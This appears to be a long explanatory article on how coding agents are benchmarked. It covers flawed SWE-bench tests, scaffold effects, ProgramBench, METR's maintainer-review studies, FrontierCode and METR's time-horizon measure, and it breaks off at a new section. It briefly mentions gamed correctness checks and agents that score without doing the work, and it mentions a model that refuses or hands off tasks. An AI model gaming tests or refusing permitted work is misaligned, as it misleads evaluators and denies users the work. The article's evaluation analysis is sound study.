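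The faults are real, though the timing justifies some suspicion about why OpenAI looked so hard for them. Anyone can check the public tasks and see that the instructions and tests don't match. Outsiders with no model to sell had found many of the same faults. OpenAI also had to admit two mistakes of its own, because it had created Verified and recommended Pro. The exact percentages are less certain, since they depend on OpenAI's filter and its definition of "broken". Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, proposes that every leaderboard publish audit results with its scores.

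In June 2026, Artificial Analysis had already replaced Pro with DeepSWE, a benchmark from the company Datacurve, in its ranking of coding agents. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 then rose from 65 to 76 points and overtook Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.8, which had 73. Claude Code with Fable 5 came first with 77. The agents had not changed, so a buyer who looked only at the ranking could have mistaken the change of test for an improvement in Codex.

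### The same model in a different scaffold

The choice of scaffold can also change which model ranks first. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American nonprofit, ran models from several companies on SWE-Bench Pro in a single scaffold called Terminus-2, which gives the model a command line and no special tools. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* compares the results with the developers' own figures and also includes runs of OpenAI's models in Codex.

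| Model | Terminus-2 | Codex | Developer's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5% | 54.7% | 57.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 38.3% | 50.7% | 54.4% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.4% | 52.1% | 52.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.7% | not run | 53.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 51.4% | not run | 51.6% |

GPT-5.4 beats Claude Opus 4.6 by about four points in the developers' figures but loses by six when both are run in Terminus-2. The smallest OpenAI model, nano, gains almost 15 points when run in Codex instead, a larger improvement than many new model releases achieve.

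CAIS's score for nano in Codex was close to OpenAI's, but its scores for the two larger models were three to four points lower. CAIS's stricter conditions may explain part of that gap. It hid each project's later history and blocked access to GitHub, the website that hosts most of the code.

Scaffolds matter partly because developers train their models to work with particular tools. When Brand and Denain ran models with Epoch AI's tools, some often misused them and so failed the task. DeepSeek's R1-0528 scored 33% on Verified in Epoch AI's setup, while DeepSeek had reported 57.6% in another scaffold. Some scaffolds also generate several solutions and submit the best one. This raises the score, but it costs more and makes the score a worse guide to what a user can expect from one attempt.

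A uniform scaffold allows a fairer comparison of models, though it may suit one company's models better than another's. Testing each model in its company's own scaffold is more informative for someone choosing a product, because that is the scaffold they will use. The official SWE-bench leaderboard gives every model the same instructions. Willison considers this important for a fair comparison, but points out that it doesn't measure the quality of the different scaffolds.

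A score also depends partly on luck, because public results for Verified usually include only one attempt per model at each problem. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (Assunção, 2026) repeated some runs in a pilot experiment and found that the same model often solved a problem on one attempt and failed it on another. Verified also has only 500 problems. If they were a random sample of similar bugs, a score of 80% would have a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points, so a lead of one or two points is weak evidence that one model is better than another.

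### Rebuilding a program from the outside

Many of these faults arise because benchmark creators reuse tests that somebody wrote for one particular fix. DeepSWE avoids this by having people write new problems and new tests for existing projects. One task is to let users of a small programming language pick out every second or third item in a list. DeepSWE's solutions need about 5.5 times as much code as those in Pro. In mid-2026, GPT-5.5 led with 70% and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 58%, according to *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt*.

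ProgramBench, which researchers from Meta, Stanford and Harvard released in May 2026, gives the agent a finished program and its user documentation. The agent can run the program but cannot read its code, and it must write a new program that behaves the same way. The 200 tasks range from small command-line tools to SQLite, a widely used database, and FFmpeg, a large program for processing video. The agent has up to six hours and no internet access.

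In *ProgramBench*, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2026) used another AI agent to write the hidden tests. That agent could read the original code, and it ran the original program with many different inputs and recorded the results. The new program passes a test if it produces the same result, so its function names and programming language make no difference. When the instructions are unclear, the agent being tested can run the original program to see what it does.

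The tests are also fairly thorough. In a sample of 100 projects, they ran an average of 80% of the lines in the original code, compared with 57% for the projects' own tests. In 12 projects that had dedicated tests of the whole program's behaviour, they ran slightly less of the code than those dedicated tests did, 62% compared with 66%. No set of tests can cover every possible input, and these tests don't measure speed or memory use, so an impractically slow copy could still pass.

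When ProgramBench launched, none of the nine models that Yang and colleagues tested fully rebuilt a program. The best, Claude Opus 4.7, passed at least 95% of the tests on 3% of the tasks. A week later GPT-5.5 became the first model to complete one, according to Snorkel AI, a company that interviewed Yang. Stronger models have come out since, but they can be hard to test. Claude Fable 5 refuses some requests or passes them to the weaker Opus 4.8, and *Claude's Benchmark Problems* gives its fallback rate on ProgramBench as 100%. A score reported for Fable 5 might therefore partly measure Opus 4.8.

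An agent can score zero even if its programs are nearly complete, because it must pass all of a task's tests, and the typical task has 770. Suppose a rebuilt program had a 99% chance of passing each test, independently of the others. Its chance of passing all 770 would be 0.99⁷⁷⁰, or about one in 2,000. At 99.9% per test, the chance would still be only 46%. Real tests are not independent, so these figures are only illustrative. Yang and colleagues defend the rule by arguing that even one failed test can reveal a fundamental flaw. They also warn that the share of tests passed is a poor measure of how much of a program works.

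Critics objected more strongly to tests that an agent could not reasonably prepare for. One critic found that the tests for seqtk, a tool for handling genetic sequences, used two commands that the documentation given to the agent did not mention. Yang and colleagues had audited all 200 tasks and reported no such cases. Either their audit missed this case or they counted something as documentation that the critic did not.

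Critics also asked how skilled people would score. Yang told Snorkel AI that rebuilding FFmpeg from scratch in a month would be beyond Yang's own ability. Without a human score, a zero is weak evidence of how agents compare with programmers. Epoch AI's MirrorCode uses a similar idea, but its creators removed programs they thought it would be unfair to ask anyone to copy. They report that AI can solve most of the remaining tasks.

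Vetto, a company that makes tasks for training and testing agents, tried to correct ProgramBench's faults with a new set of 50 tasks, described in *ProgramBench Vetted*. Several leading models write tests for each program separately, and Vetto then removes tests that check the same behaviour twice, so that an agent can't earn credit repeatedly for one simple feature. Other agents look for leftover files that reveal the original code and for ways to score points without doing the work, and people decide the unclear cases. Vetto kept the rule that an agent must pass every test to solve a task, but it also reports the average share of tests passed.

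## Is code that passes the tests good enough to use?

Software maintainers reject a lot of working code because they will have to look after it for years. METR has twice measured how often they would reject working code written by agents. Cognition, the maker of Devin, now runs a benchmark that tries to grade code as a maintainer would.

### Eighteen issues, no finished fixes

The first clear measurement came from METR's *Research Update* in August 2025. METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in a basic scaffold, 18 issues from two large open-source projects: 15 from stdlib-js (a library of JavaScript functions) and three from Hypothesis (a testing tool for Python). The projects' developers had taken between 20 minutes and four hours per issue, with an average of 1.3 hours. Resolving one issue meant writing a function that cuts a piece out of a text without splitting an emoji that the computer stores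 as several characters.

The agent passed the developers' tests 38% of the time, with a margin of error of 19 percentage points. METR left out runs in which the agent had found the human fix on GitHub. METR's staff then read 15 submissions, four that had passed the tests and 11 that had failed, and judged none ready to merge.

| Defect | Passed the tests (4 submissions) | Failed the tests (11 submissions) |
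|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 25% | 100% |
| Too few tests of its own | 100% | 91% |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 75% | 89% |
| Errors in formatting, style checks or data types | 75% | 73% |
| Other quality problems, such as wordy or fragile code | 50% | 64% |

Every submission had at least three of these defects. Apart from the first row, the submissions that passed were not much better than the ones that failed. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix a passing submission, about a third of the time the job had taken. The estimate is rough, and the people who made it do not maintain the projects.

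Zero out of 15 is limited evidence about code that passes the tests, because only four of the 15 submissions had passed. Even if half of all passing submissions were good enough to merge, there would be a one in 16 chance that none of the four was. Both projects are also mature and have strict standards, and METR spent only a few hours improving the agent's instructions.

### Four maintainers and 296 pull requests

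METR's March 2026 study was much larger, and its judges were maintainers, two from scikit-learn (a machine-learning library), one from Sphinx (a tool for producing documentation) and one from pytest (a testing tool). They reviewed 296 agent-written pull requests, covering 95 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified. The code came from five models: GPT-5 and four versions of Claude, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5.

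The maintainers worked on GitHub, as they normally do, and METR did not tell them who or what had written each change. METR also asked them to ignore missing tests, a defect in all four passing submissions in the earlier study. In that respect, the standard was more lenient than in real life.

METR assumed that maintainers would reject any submission that failed the benchmark's hidden tests. This is a little unfair to the agents, since hidden tests sometimes fail good code. When maintainers checked 31 failing submissions, covering 27 problems, they found a valid fix for only one problem. But METR had not picked those submissions at random, and OpenAI's audit of the same benchmark suggests that the tests reject valid fixes more often than this.

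Merge rates averaged 24.2 percentage points below test scores. METR also expresses results as the length of task, in human working time, that an agent completes half the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was about 50 minutes when judged by the tests and about 8 minutes when judged by the maintainers. Both figures are rough because the benchmark's tasks cover a narrow range of lengths.

### Allowing for strict reviewers

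Maintainers disagree with one another, and they reject work by people too. A low merge rate for agents could therefore mean only that the reviewers were hard to please. METR used human-written code to measure how hard:

1. It took 47 fixes that people had written for these problems. The projects had merged all of them at the time.
2. It mixed them in with the agents' work. The maintainers knew that people had written some of the pull requests, but METR did not say which ones or that the projects had already accepted them.
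3. The maintainers accepted 68% of the human fixes, so they turned away about a third of the work that their own projects had once merged.
4. METR divided each agent's merge rate by 68%. An agent whose code the maintainers accepted 34% of the time gets an adjusted score of 34 ÷ 68, or 50%, which means that its work did half as well as the human fixes.
5. METR left the test scores alone, because every human fix passes the hidden tests.

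The average gap is 34.9 points without the adjustment and 24.2 with it, so the reviewers' general strictness accounts for nearly a third of the unadjusted gap. These figures imply that the agents passed the tests on about 58% of problems on average, and that the maintainers would have merged about 23%, which the adjustment raises to about a third. The maintainers would therefore have rejected about 60% of the code that passed, or a little over 40% after the adjustment. METR describes the adjusted result as roughly half.

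The 68% acceptance rate is uncertain because it is based on only 47 human fixes, and METR's margins of error don't account for this. If the 47 were a random sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%, which would put the gap between about 16 and 30 points. The maintainers may also have recognised some of the human fixes and approved them with less scrutiny, which would make the gap look too large. But these problems seem unlikely to account for the whole gap, which appears in all three projects, at 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest.

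Strictness about small details does not explain the gap either. The maintainers judged the human fixes to be 90% of the way to a mergeable change on average, so many of the rejections of those fixes were probably over small things. METR therefore tried a looser rule that counted a submission as a success if it was more than 80% of the way there. The agents' scores were still only about half as high as their test scores.

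### Broken code and untidy code

The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Some of the code that had passed the tests failed to solve the reported problem, contained bugs or broke something else in the project. Better tests could in principle have caught these failures. Other code worked but was too long or ignored the project's conventions, and METR classed this as a code quality problem.

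Whether clumsy but correct code is good enough depends on how it will be used. A person who needs a script for one afternoon can put up with clumsy code, but not with code that gives wrong answers. The maintainers of a project that hundreds of people will edit over the next ten years have good reason to reject both.

The mix of reasons for rejecting code changed from model to model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found more cases where its passing code did not do the job. Claude Opus 4 hardly raised the merge rate, but it wrote working but poor-quality code for many problems on which the earlier model had failed the tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on code quality. GPT-5 passed about as many tests as the best Claude models but wrote noticeably worse code.

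### First drafts

METR's study compares agents' first drafts with human work that had already been through review. Each agent had one attempt and never saw a reviewer's comments, whereas a human contributor usually gets feedback and revises. METR does not claim that agents are incapable of writing mergeable code, and it thinks better instructions could solve many of the quality problems.

This caveat is fair, and it limits the result to agents that work unsupervised. It is less reassuring for a company that hopes to save its reviewers' time, because somebody has to write the feedback. METR also thinks the gap makes it slightly less surprising that AI slowed down experienced developers in its early-2025 trial.

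METR's evidence on whether the gap is closing is much weaker. Across the five models, merge rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, which suggests a growing gap. But the standard error is 5.5 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The difference shrinks to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR counts only models that were the best available at release. In scikit-learn, the gap narrowed. Five models from little more than a year are too few to settle the question, and all of them are now old.

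### FrontierCode

Evidence on current models comes mainly from FrontierCode, a benchmark that Cognition launched in June 2026 and replaced with a harder version in October. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 20 open-source maintainers built the tasks from their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each. The agent gets a short description of the job and the project's rules on testing and style. It has to work out the rest from the code, as a new contributor would.

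No maintainer reads the agent's submission. Instead, the maintainer who sets a task also writes a list of criteria for it, and software applies them to every submission. The checks include:

- **Hidden tests.** If a good solution uses a different function name from the one in the tests, a language model adapts the tests to fit. This is meant to avoid the overly strict tests found in other benchmarks.
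- **The agent's own tests.** The grading software runs them on the original, faulty code, where they should fail. A test that passes there has not detected the fault.
- **Scope.** The change must stay within limits on which files it touches and how many lines it alters.
- **Readability and design.** A language model reads the change and judges it against the maintainer's written criteria.

The maintainer marks a criterion as a blocker if a real project would reject any change that failed it. A submission that fails any blocker scores zero. Any other submission earns the weighted share of the criteria it meets.

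Blockers can be demanding. In one task in the first version, the agent had to send all of a program's warnings through a single new function. For multi-line warnings, Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line and printed the rest directly. A user would see no difference. But if someone later changed the function to send warnings elsewhere, only the first line of each multi-line warning would go there, so the submission scored zero.

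Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) describes a stricter test. It draws on 55% more projects and has 43% more blockers, with more weight on thoroughness. If the instructions mention a bug in one part of the code and the same bug exists in a related part, for example, the agent should fix both. Scores fell for every model in Cognition's comparison with version 1.1, an earlier revision:

| Model | Version 2.0 | Version 1.1 | Fall in points |
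|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | 21.2 |
| SWE-2 (Cognition) | 23.9% | 50.0% | 26.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% | 26.5 |

In November, Anthropic published a comparison in which its new Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 42.8% and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 41.1%. Franzen (2026) points out in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* that Fable ran at a very high effort setting and Carbon at a medium one, so the lead over Carbon may partly reflect the settings. But more effort does not always help, as Fable scored lower at its maximum setting, which cost $44.70 per task, than at the setting just below it.

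The share of submissions that clear every blocker is at least as high as the 49.1% score, because submissions that clear them can still lose marks for style. If those submissions earned 90% of the available marks on average, for instance, about 55% of all submissions would have cleared the blockers. The score is therefore not the percentage of changes that maintainers would merge.

### Who grades the grader?

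Cognition sells a coding agent and trains models for it, so it has a stake in how models rank on FrontierCode. In September 2026, *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) promoted the company's new model by reporting that it scored 50.0% on FrontierCode 1.1, less than a point behind Claude Fable 5.1, and was 64% cheaper. Six weeks later, Cognition published the model's score on version 2.0, which was less than half as high.

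The table gives little evidence that Cognition tuned SWE-2 to the old tasks. Cognition built SWE-2 by training Kimi K3 further, and Kimi K3's score fell just as steeply. SWE-2 was about six points ahead of Kimi K3 on both versions, so the benefit of the extra training carried over to the new test.

Cognition also has business ties to Anthropic, which is near the top of its ranking. Silas Alberti, one of FrontierCode's creators, appears in Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* (2026), a customer story about using Claude inside Devin. None of this shows that the scores are wrong, but outsiders have few ways to check them. Cognition keeps the tasks private to prevent contamination, so outsiders can't search them for faults as they did with SWE-Bench Pro. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* copies that version's results from Cognition's leaderboard without rerunning the tests.

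Cognition's main evidence that the grading is accurate is its own analysis, which found 81% fewer errors than in SWE-Bench Pro. Lu and colleagues are inconsistent about whether this figure covers only bad code that passes or also good code that fails. A more convincing check would be to have maintainers judge a sample of the graded submissions without seeing the grades, then compare their judgments with the grades.

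Snorkel AI's Senior SWE-bench, a separate benchmark, also requires code to be both correct and in good taste. Four leading models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol, tied for first place in autumn 2026 with 34.7%. Snorkel is a commercial company too, and its tasks are different, so this result supports only the general finding that the best agents fall well short when code is also judged on quality.

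FrontierCode also has no human baseline like METR's 47 human fixes. In 80% of the tasks in version 2.0, the reference solution differs from the change that the project merged, partly because Cognition's reviewers found unhandled cases in the originals. The benchmark may therefore hold agents to a higher standard than the projects apply to people. METR's maintainers rejected about a third of the human work they saw, and skilled programmers new to these projects might also score well below 100% on FrontierCode. Until someone measures how such programmers score, it is unclear how much of the gap between 49.1% and a perfect score is due to the agents' shortcomings.

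## How long a task can agents finish, and how sure is the measurement?

METR's best-known measure of an agent is its time horizon, which is the length of task the agent completes half the time. Task length is measured by how long skilled people take to do the work. METR also used this measure in its study with maintainers. Unlike a benchmark score, a time horizon has no maximum, so models from 2019 and 2026 can appear on the same chart.

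Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes that researchers, engineers and businesspeople constantly repost that chart, often to suggest that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. But the measure is easy to misread. An agent with a 40-hour horizon does not necessarily run for 40 hours, and it cannot do everything a person can do in 40 hours.

### How METR calculates a horizon

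*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest, identifying which of four files is a shell script, takes people three seconds. A nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation. An eight-hour task is to write CUDA kernels that make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times as fast.

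The calculation has four steps:

1. Time skilled people on each task. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts, which gives less weight to one very slow person than an ordinary average would.
2. Run the agent on each task about eight times, and count every run as a success or a failure. If a task has a sliding scale of scores, the agent must match a human score to succeed.
3. Fit a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the logarithm of the task's length.
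4. Find the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The formula for the curve is:

p = σ(β × (log h − log t))

- **p** is the chance that the agent succeeds at the task.
- **t** is the time that skilled people take.
- **h** is the agent's 50% time horizon.
- **β** is how steeply the agent's chances fall as tasks get longer.
- **σ** is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1.

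METR takes t from the human timings and chooses the h and β that best match the agent's runs. When a task is exactly as long as the horizon, log h − log t is zero, and σ(0) is one half.

### What a 40-hour horizon promises

Suppose METR tests an invented agent and finds a horizon of 40 hours, or about a working week. Suppose also that the agent's log-odds of success fall by 0.7 each time the task doubles in length. (The odds of success are p ÷ (1 − p), so an 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that number. With base-2 logarithms in the formula, β is 0.7.) The agent's chances are then:

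| Length of task for a skilled person | Agent's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 160 hours | 20% |
| 80 hours | 33% |
| 40 hours | 50% |
| 20 hours | 67% |
| 10 hours | 80% |
| 5 hours | 89% |
| 25 minutes | 99% |

An 80% chance corresponds to log-odds of 1.39. Halving the task's length adds 0.7 to the log-odds, so reaching 80% takes about two halvings, from 40 hours to 10. A 99% chance corresponds to log-odds of 4.6, which takes about 6.6 halvings, from 40 hours to 25 minutes.

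An agent's time horizon, the length of task it can finish at a given success rate, is much shorter at 80% success than at 50%. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, and *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) puts the 80% horizon at about a quarter of the 50% horizon.

A customer who can tolerate only one failure in 100 can therefore rely on this agent only for jobs of less than half an hour, not for a week's work. Dividing a long project into short jobs doesn't remove the need for someone to catch and repair failures. A 40-hour project makes 96 jobs of 25 minutes. If each has a 99% chance of success, independently of the others, the chance that all 96 succeed is 0.99⁹⁶, or 38%. A 50% success rate can still be useful when failures do little harm and are easy to spot. In a search for faster code, for example,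 a wrong answer just means trying again, provided that the correctness check works better than Sakana's did.

The 99% horizon is also much less certain than the 50% one. Kwa and colleagues wrote that they had too few tasks to measure even a 95% horizon with confidence. To measure a 99% horizon, METR would need hundreds of varied tasks at each length and almost no faulty ones. If two tasks in 100 were impossible, even a perfect agent would score 98% and appear to have no 99% horizon.

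The answer also depends on the assumed shape of the curve. If an agent ran the same small risk of failure in each hour's worth of work, its success rate would have a half-life, halving each time the task grew by a fixed length. The invented agent's 80% horizon would then be about 13 hours and its 99% horizon about 35 minutes. The curve also averages over many tasks, so an 80% success rate does not show whether the agent would succeed every time at a particular task.

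### From two seconds to twelve hours

Kwa and colleagues estimated a horizon of two seconds for GPT-2 (2019) and 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 (2025). The horizons of leading models doubled every 207 days over those six years (95% confidence interval 166 to 240 days).

In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded the suite to 228 tasks, increased the number lasting eight hours or longer from 14 to 31, and re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models. A few weeks later, METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, an estimate Cotra (2026) discusses in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

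| Model | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 3.6 minutes | 1.6 to 7.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The new tasks also changed the estimated growth rate. For models released since 2023, the doubling time was 165 days with the old suite and 131 days with the new one. Among the models METR re-estimated, estimates fell for most older ones and rose for most newer ones. The estimate for the GPT-4 version in the table fell by 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. METR considers the new suite better but acknowledges that the trend is somewhat sensitive to the choice of tasks.

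Cotra, who works at METR, predicted in January that the longest horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, with a one in five chance that it would exceed 40 hours. By early March, Cotra thought these forecasts were much too conservative.

METR was also running out of tasks that the best models could not do. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the expanded suite as "nearly saturated". In April, Lee warned in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) that the chart might soon be obsolete. In June, METR (2026) gave Claude Mythos 5 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on what the model could do. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model tested by METR had solved before, but it still occasionally misread subtle instructions.

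### The November 2026 update

METR published a new version of the chart on 20 November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The full title also includes the claim that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update covers publicly available models, unlike METR's assessment of Anthropic's internal research two weeks earlier.

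The new suite includes tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the original ones, as well as more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The best models now have horizons of about a working week. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report by The Information that names OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as one of them and gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months. Faisal's headline omits that a horizon of a week means success about half the time.

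These results fit the earlier ones fairly well. A horizon that doubles every 3.6 months would grow from 12 hours in February to 48 hours in September. But the agreement is weak evidence because the interval around the 12-hour estimate was so wide.

Whether progress has sped up depends on which earlier estimate is used for comparison. The new doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, is much shorter than the seven months in the original paper and somewhat shorter than METR's 131 days for models since 2023. But it is longer than the 89 days METR had calculated for models since 2024, which could equally suggest a slight slowdown. The task suites also differ, and an earlier change of suite had shifted the doubling time by about a fifth.

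Even without a further acceleration, horizons have grown faster than Kwa and colleagues expected in the original paper. They extended the long-run trend, and their central estimate was that horizons would reach one month, or 167 working hours, in mid-2029. They noted that the faster trend of 2024 and 2025 would bring this forward to 2027 or even late 2026. At one doubling every 3.6 months, a 40-hour horizon would reach 167 hours in about seven and a half months, around the middle of 2027.

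### Tasks that need judgment

All the original tasks were scored automatically. The update adds tasks that people have to judge, chosen because they matter for automating AI research.

In one exercise, models designed new evaluations of AI systems and METR's researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. It also reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached what METR calls "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". These results are hard to reconcile unless a design could clear METR's bar without being useful to its staff. Faisal summarizes the results as no model clearing the bar, which matches the staff's verdict on usefulness better than it matches METR's wording about the newest models.

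In another exercise, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR had used related tests earlier in the year. Its September assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 included Sunlight, in which an agent does open-ended research and writes a report, and Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, a benchmark of conceptual reasoning. In June, during an open-ended research task, METR had seen Mythos 5 make poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise.

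Training may explain part of the difference between these results and the week-long horizons. Developers improve models through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. This works well in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, but is harder to apply to choices such as which research direction to pursue. A model can therefore improve quickly on the chart's tasks but more slowly at making such choices.

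Judgment is improving too, if METR's descriptions of the evaluation designs are reliable. But a move from "clearly below" to "borderline above" is not enough to calculate a doubling time, and the scores partly reflect what METR's own staff find useful. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on tasks like these to remain hard to establish. Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientist who co-leads the CRUX papers, welcomed the new exercises and was not surprised by the models' weakness, but thought much more work was needed.

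OpenAI found a similar gap in its own data that same week. Its models did worse on real tasks from its employees than on the easier, more verifiable tasks in METR's original suite. According to Newsroom America, people disagree about what the gap means.

### Tidy tasks and messy work

Critics of the chart often object first that its tasks are unrealistic. Kwa and colleagues concede much of this. They wrote that real tasks are rarely scored automatically and often involve other people or agents, limited resources, changing conditions and a need for high reliability.

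In the first version of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), METR checked each of the longer tasks for 16 kinds of "messiness", such as novelty, a finite resource or the need to coordinate in real time. Each additional kind lowered agents' success rate by about eight percentage points compared with what the task's length would predict. However, agents had improved about equally fast on the messier and the tidier tasks. On tasks of under an hour, success rates in both groups had risen by 40 percentage points since January 2023.

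METR replies that messiness lowers the time horizon without slowing its growth. This is reasonable for the tasks METR tested, but none of them had more than eight of the 16 kinds of messiness, and the average was 3.2. Kwa and colleagues thought that writing a good research paper would have between nine and 15. If their result held for tasks that messy, the success rate would be at least 47 percentage points lower than for a task of the same length and average messiness, though this estimate is little better than guesswork. The models they tested are also now old.

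The November exercises are a better reply because they test some of the missing skills directly. But the week-long horizons still describe performance on METR's selection of tasks, so the objection to them remains. METR's own study of merged code shows that the effect can be large. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was six times shorter when maintainers judged the work.

### A week for whom?

A task can take a newcomer much longer than someone who already knows the project, so it has no single human completion time. METR usually hires skilled people who know the field but have never seen the task.

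Kwa and colleagues compared contractors with maintainers on five real issues from METR's own software. The contractors took five to 18 times as long. The agents' success rates were about what METR would expect from the contractors' times, but lower than it would expect from the maintainers' times.

If the same ratios applied to longer work, a task that takes a newcomer 40 hours would take an experienced maintainer about two to eight hours. Five issues from one organisation are too few to make this conversion reliable. Still, an agent with a week-long horizon may not be able to do what a company's own engineers do in a week, and it is fairer to compare it with a newly hired contractor.

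### Few long tasks and few human timings

METR has few long tasks mostly because timing people on them is expensive. The original study used more than 800 human attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. METR recorded people's screens to prevent cheating and paid bonuses for success and speed, but only 286 of the 558 attempts at the longer tasks succeeded. At that rate, getting three successful timings of a 40-hour task would take about six attempts and up to 240 hours of skilled work.

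METR therefore estimates how long many tasks take people. Time Horizon 1.1 has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and only five of them have times measured from people. When nobody had been timed successfully completing a task, METR based its estimate on how long similar tasks took and on less formal attempts by people checking the task. METR discloses these limits and has kept adding long tasks to address the shortage of them.

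The shortage largely explains the interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The model solved so many of the tasks that its horizon depended on a few very long ones, and METR had often guessed how long those would take people. The top of the interval is more than 12 times the bottom, which amounts to over a year of progress if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months.

Cotra does not take the 12-hour figure literally. Kwa and colleagues had already explained that they trusted the trend more than the horizon of any one model. If the suite contains unusually easy tasks, every model's horizon will look too long, but the measured growth rate may still be about right.

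ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested this reasoning nine days after the November update. METR treats each human time as exact and ignores failed attempts. ErnestScribbler's analysis allowed for uncertainty in the times and found that:

- the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation;
- the confidence intervals for individual horizons became 14% wider;
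- counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%;
- a consistent error as large as the usual difference between people could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

For an agent with an estimated horizon of 40 hours, that last error would mean a true horizon from about 17 to 92 hours. Counting the failures raises horizons, presumably because many of the people who failed would have needed longer than those who succeeded, so METR's times are too short.

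The check supports METR's confidence in the trend, with two reservations. It varied the human times but not the choice of tasks, which had changed the doubling time by a fifth in January. ErnestScribbler also lacked the data to test whether METR had given harder tasks to stronger people. If METR had, the long tasks would look shorter than they are, and horizons would be growing faster than the chart shows.

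### Unequal doublings

Doublings that look equal on the chart can differ in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) tested this with METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI models, using a flexible curve instead of assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a human needs. Between two and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. Outside that range, the usual assumption was close to correct. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

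Leading models crossed the easy stretch between late 2023, when GPT-4's horizon was about four minutes, and early 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was about an hour. Some of the rapid growth in that period may therefore reflect the tasks more than the models. Today's best models have horizons far beyond 30 minutes, so the easy stretch can't explain their recent gains, but it is a reason for caution about any trend line that starts in 2023.

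The flat stretch also makes the invented agent's 25-minute figure even less certain. If two-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally difficult, a tiny change in the agent's success rate could move its 99% horizon from one end of that range to the other.

Human time is an imperfect guide to difficulty in other ways. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* notes that some spatial puzzles are quick for people but hard for AI, while AI can quickly do some work that would take people an extremely long time. Kwa and colleagues found that task length predicted models' average success well across the suite, but that tasks of the same length varied widely in difficulty for models. Fithian recommends reading horizons alongside plots of how well human time predicts an AI's results, especially as benchmarks add longer tasks. Kinniment and colleagues included an appendix of time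 horizon diagnostics in the November update.

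## Can agents reproduce published research or improve on it?

A published paper makes a convenient test for an agent because somebody has already done the work and anyone can look up the result. The tests differ mainly in how much of that work the agent receives. In the easiest, it gets the paper's code and data and only has to get the code running. In harder ones, it gets part of the code or none of it. In the most ambitious, it has to improve on the paper's results.

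### Running the authors' code

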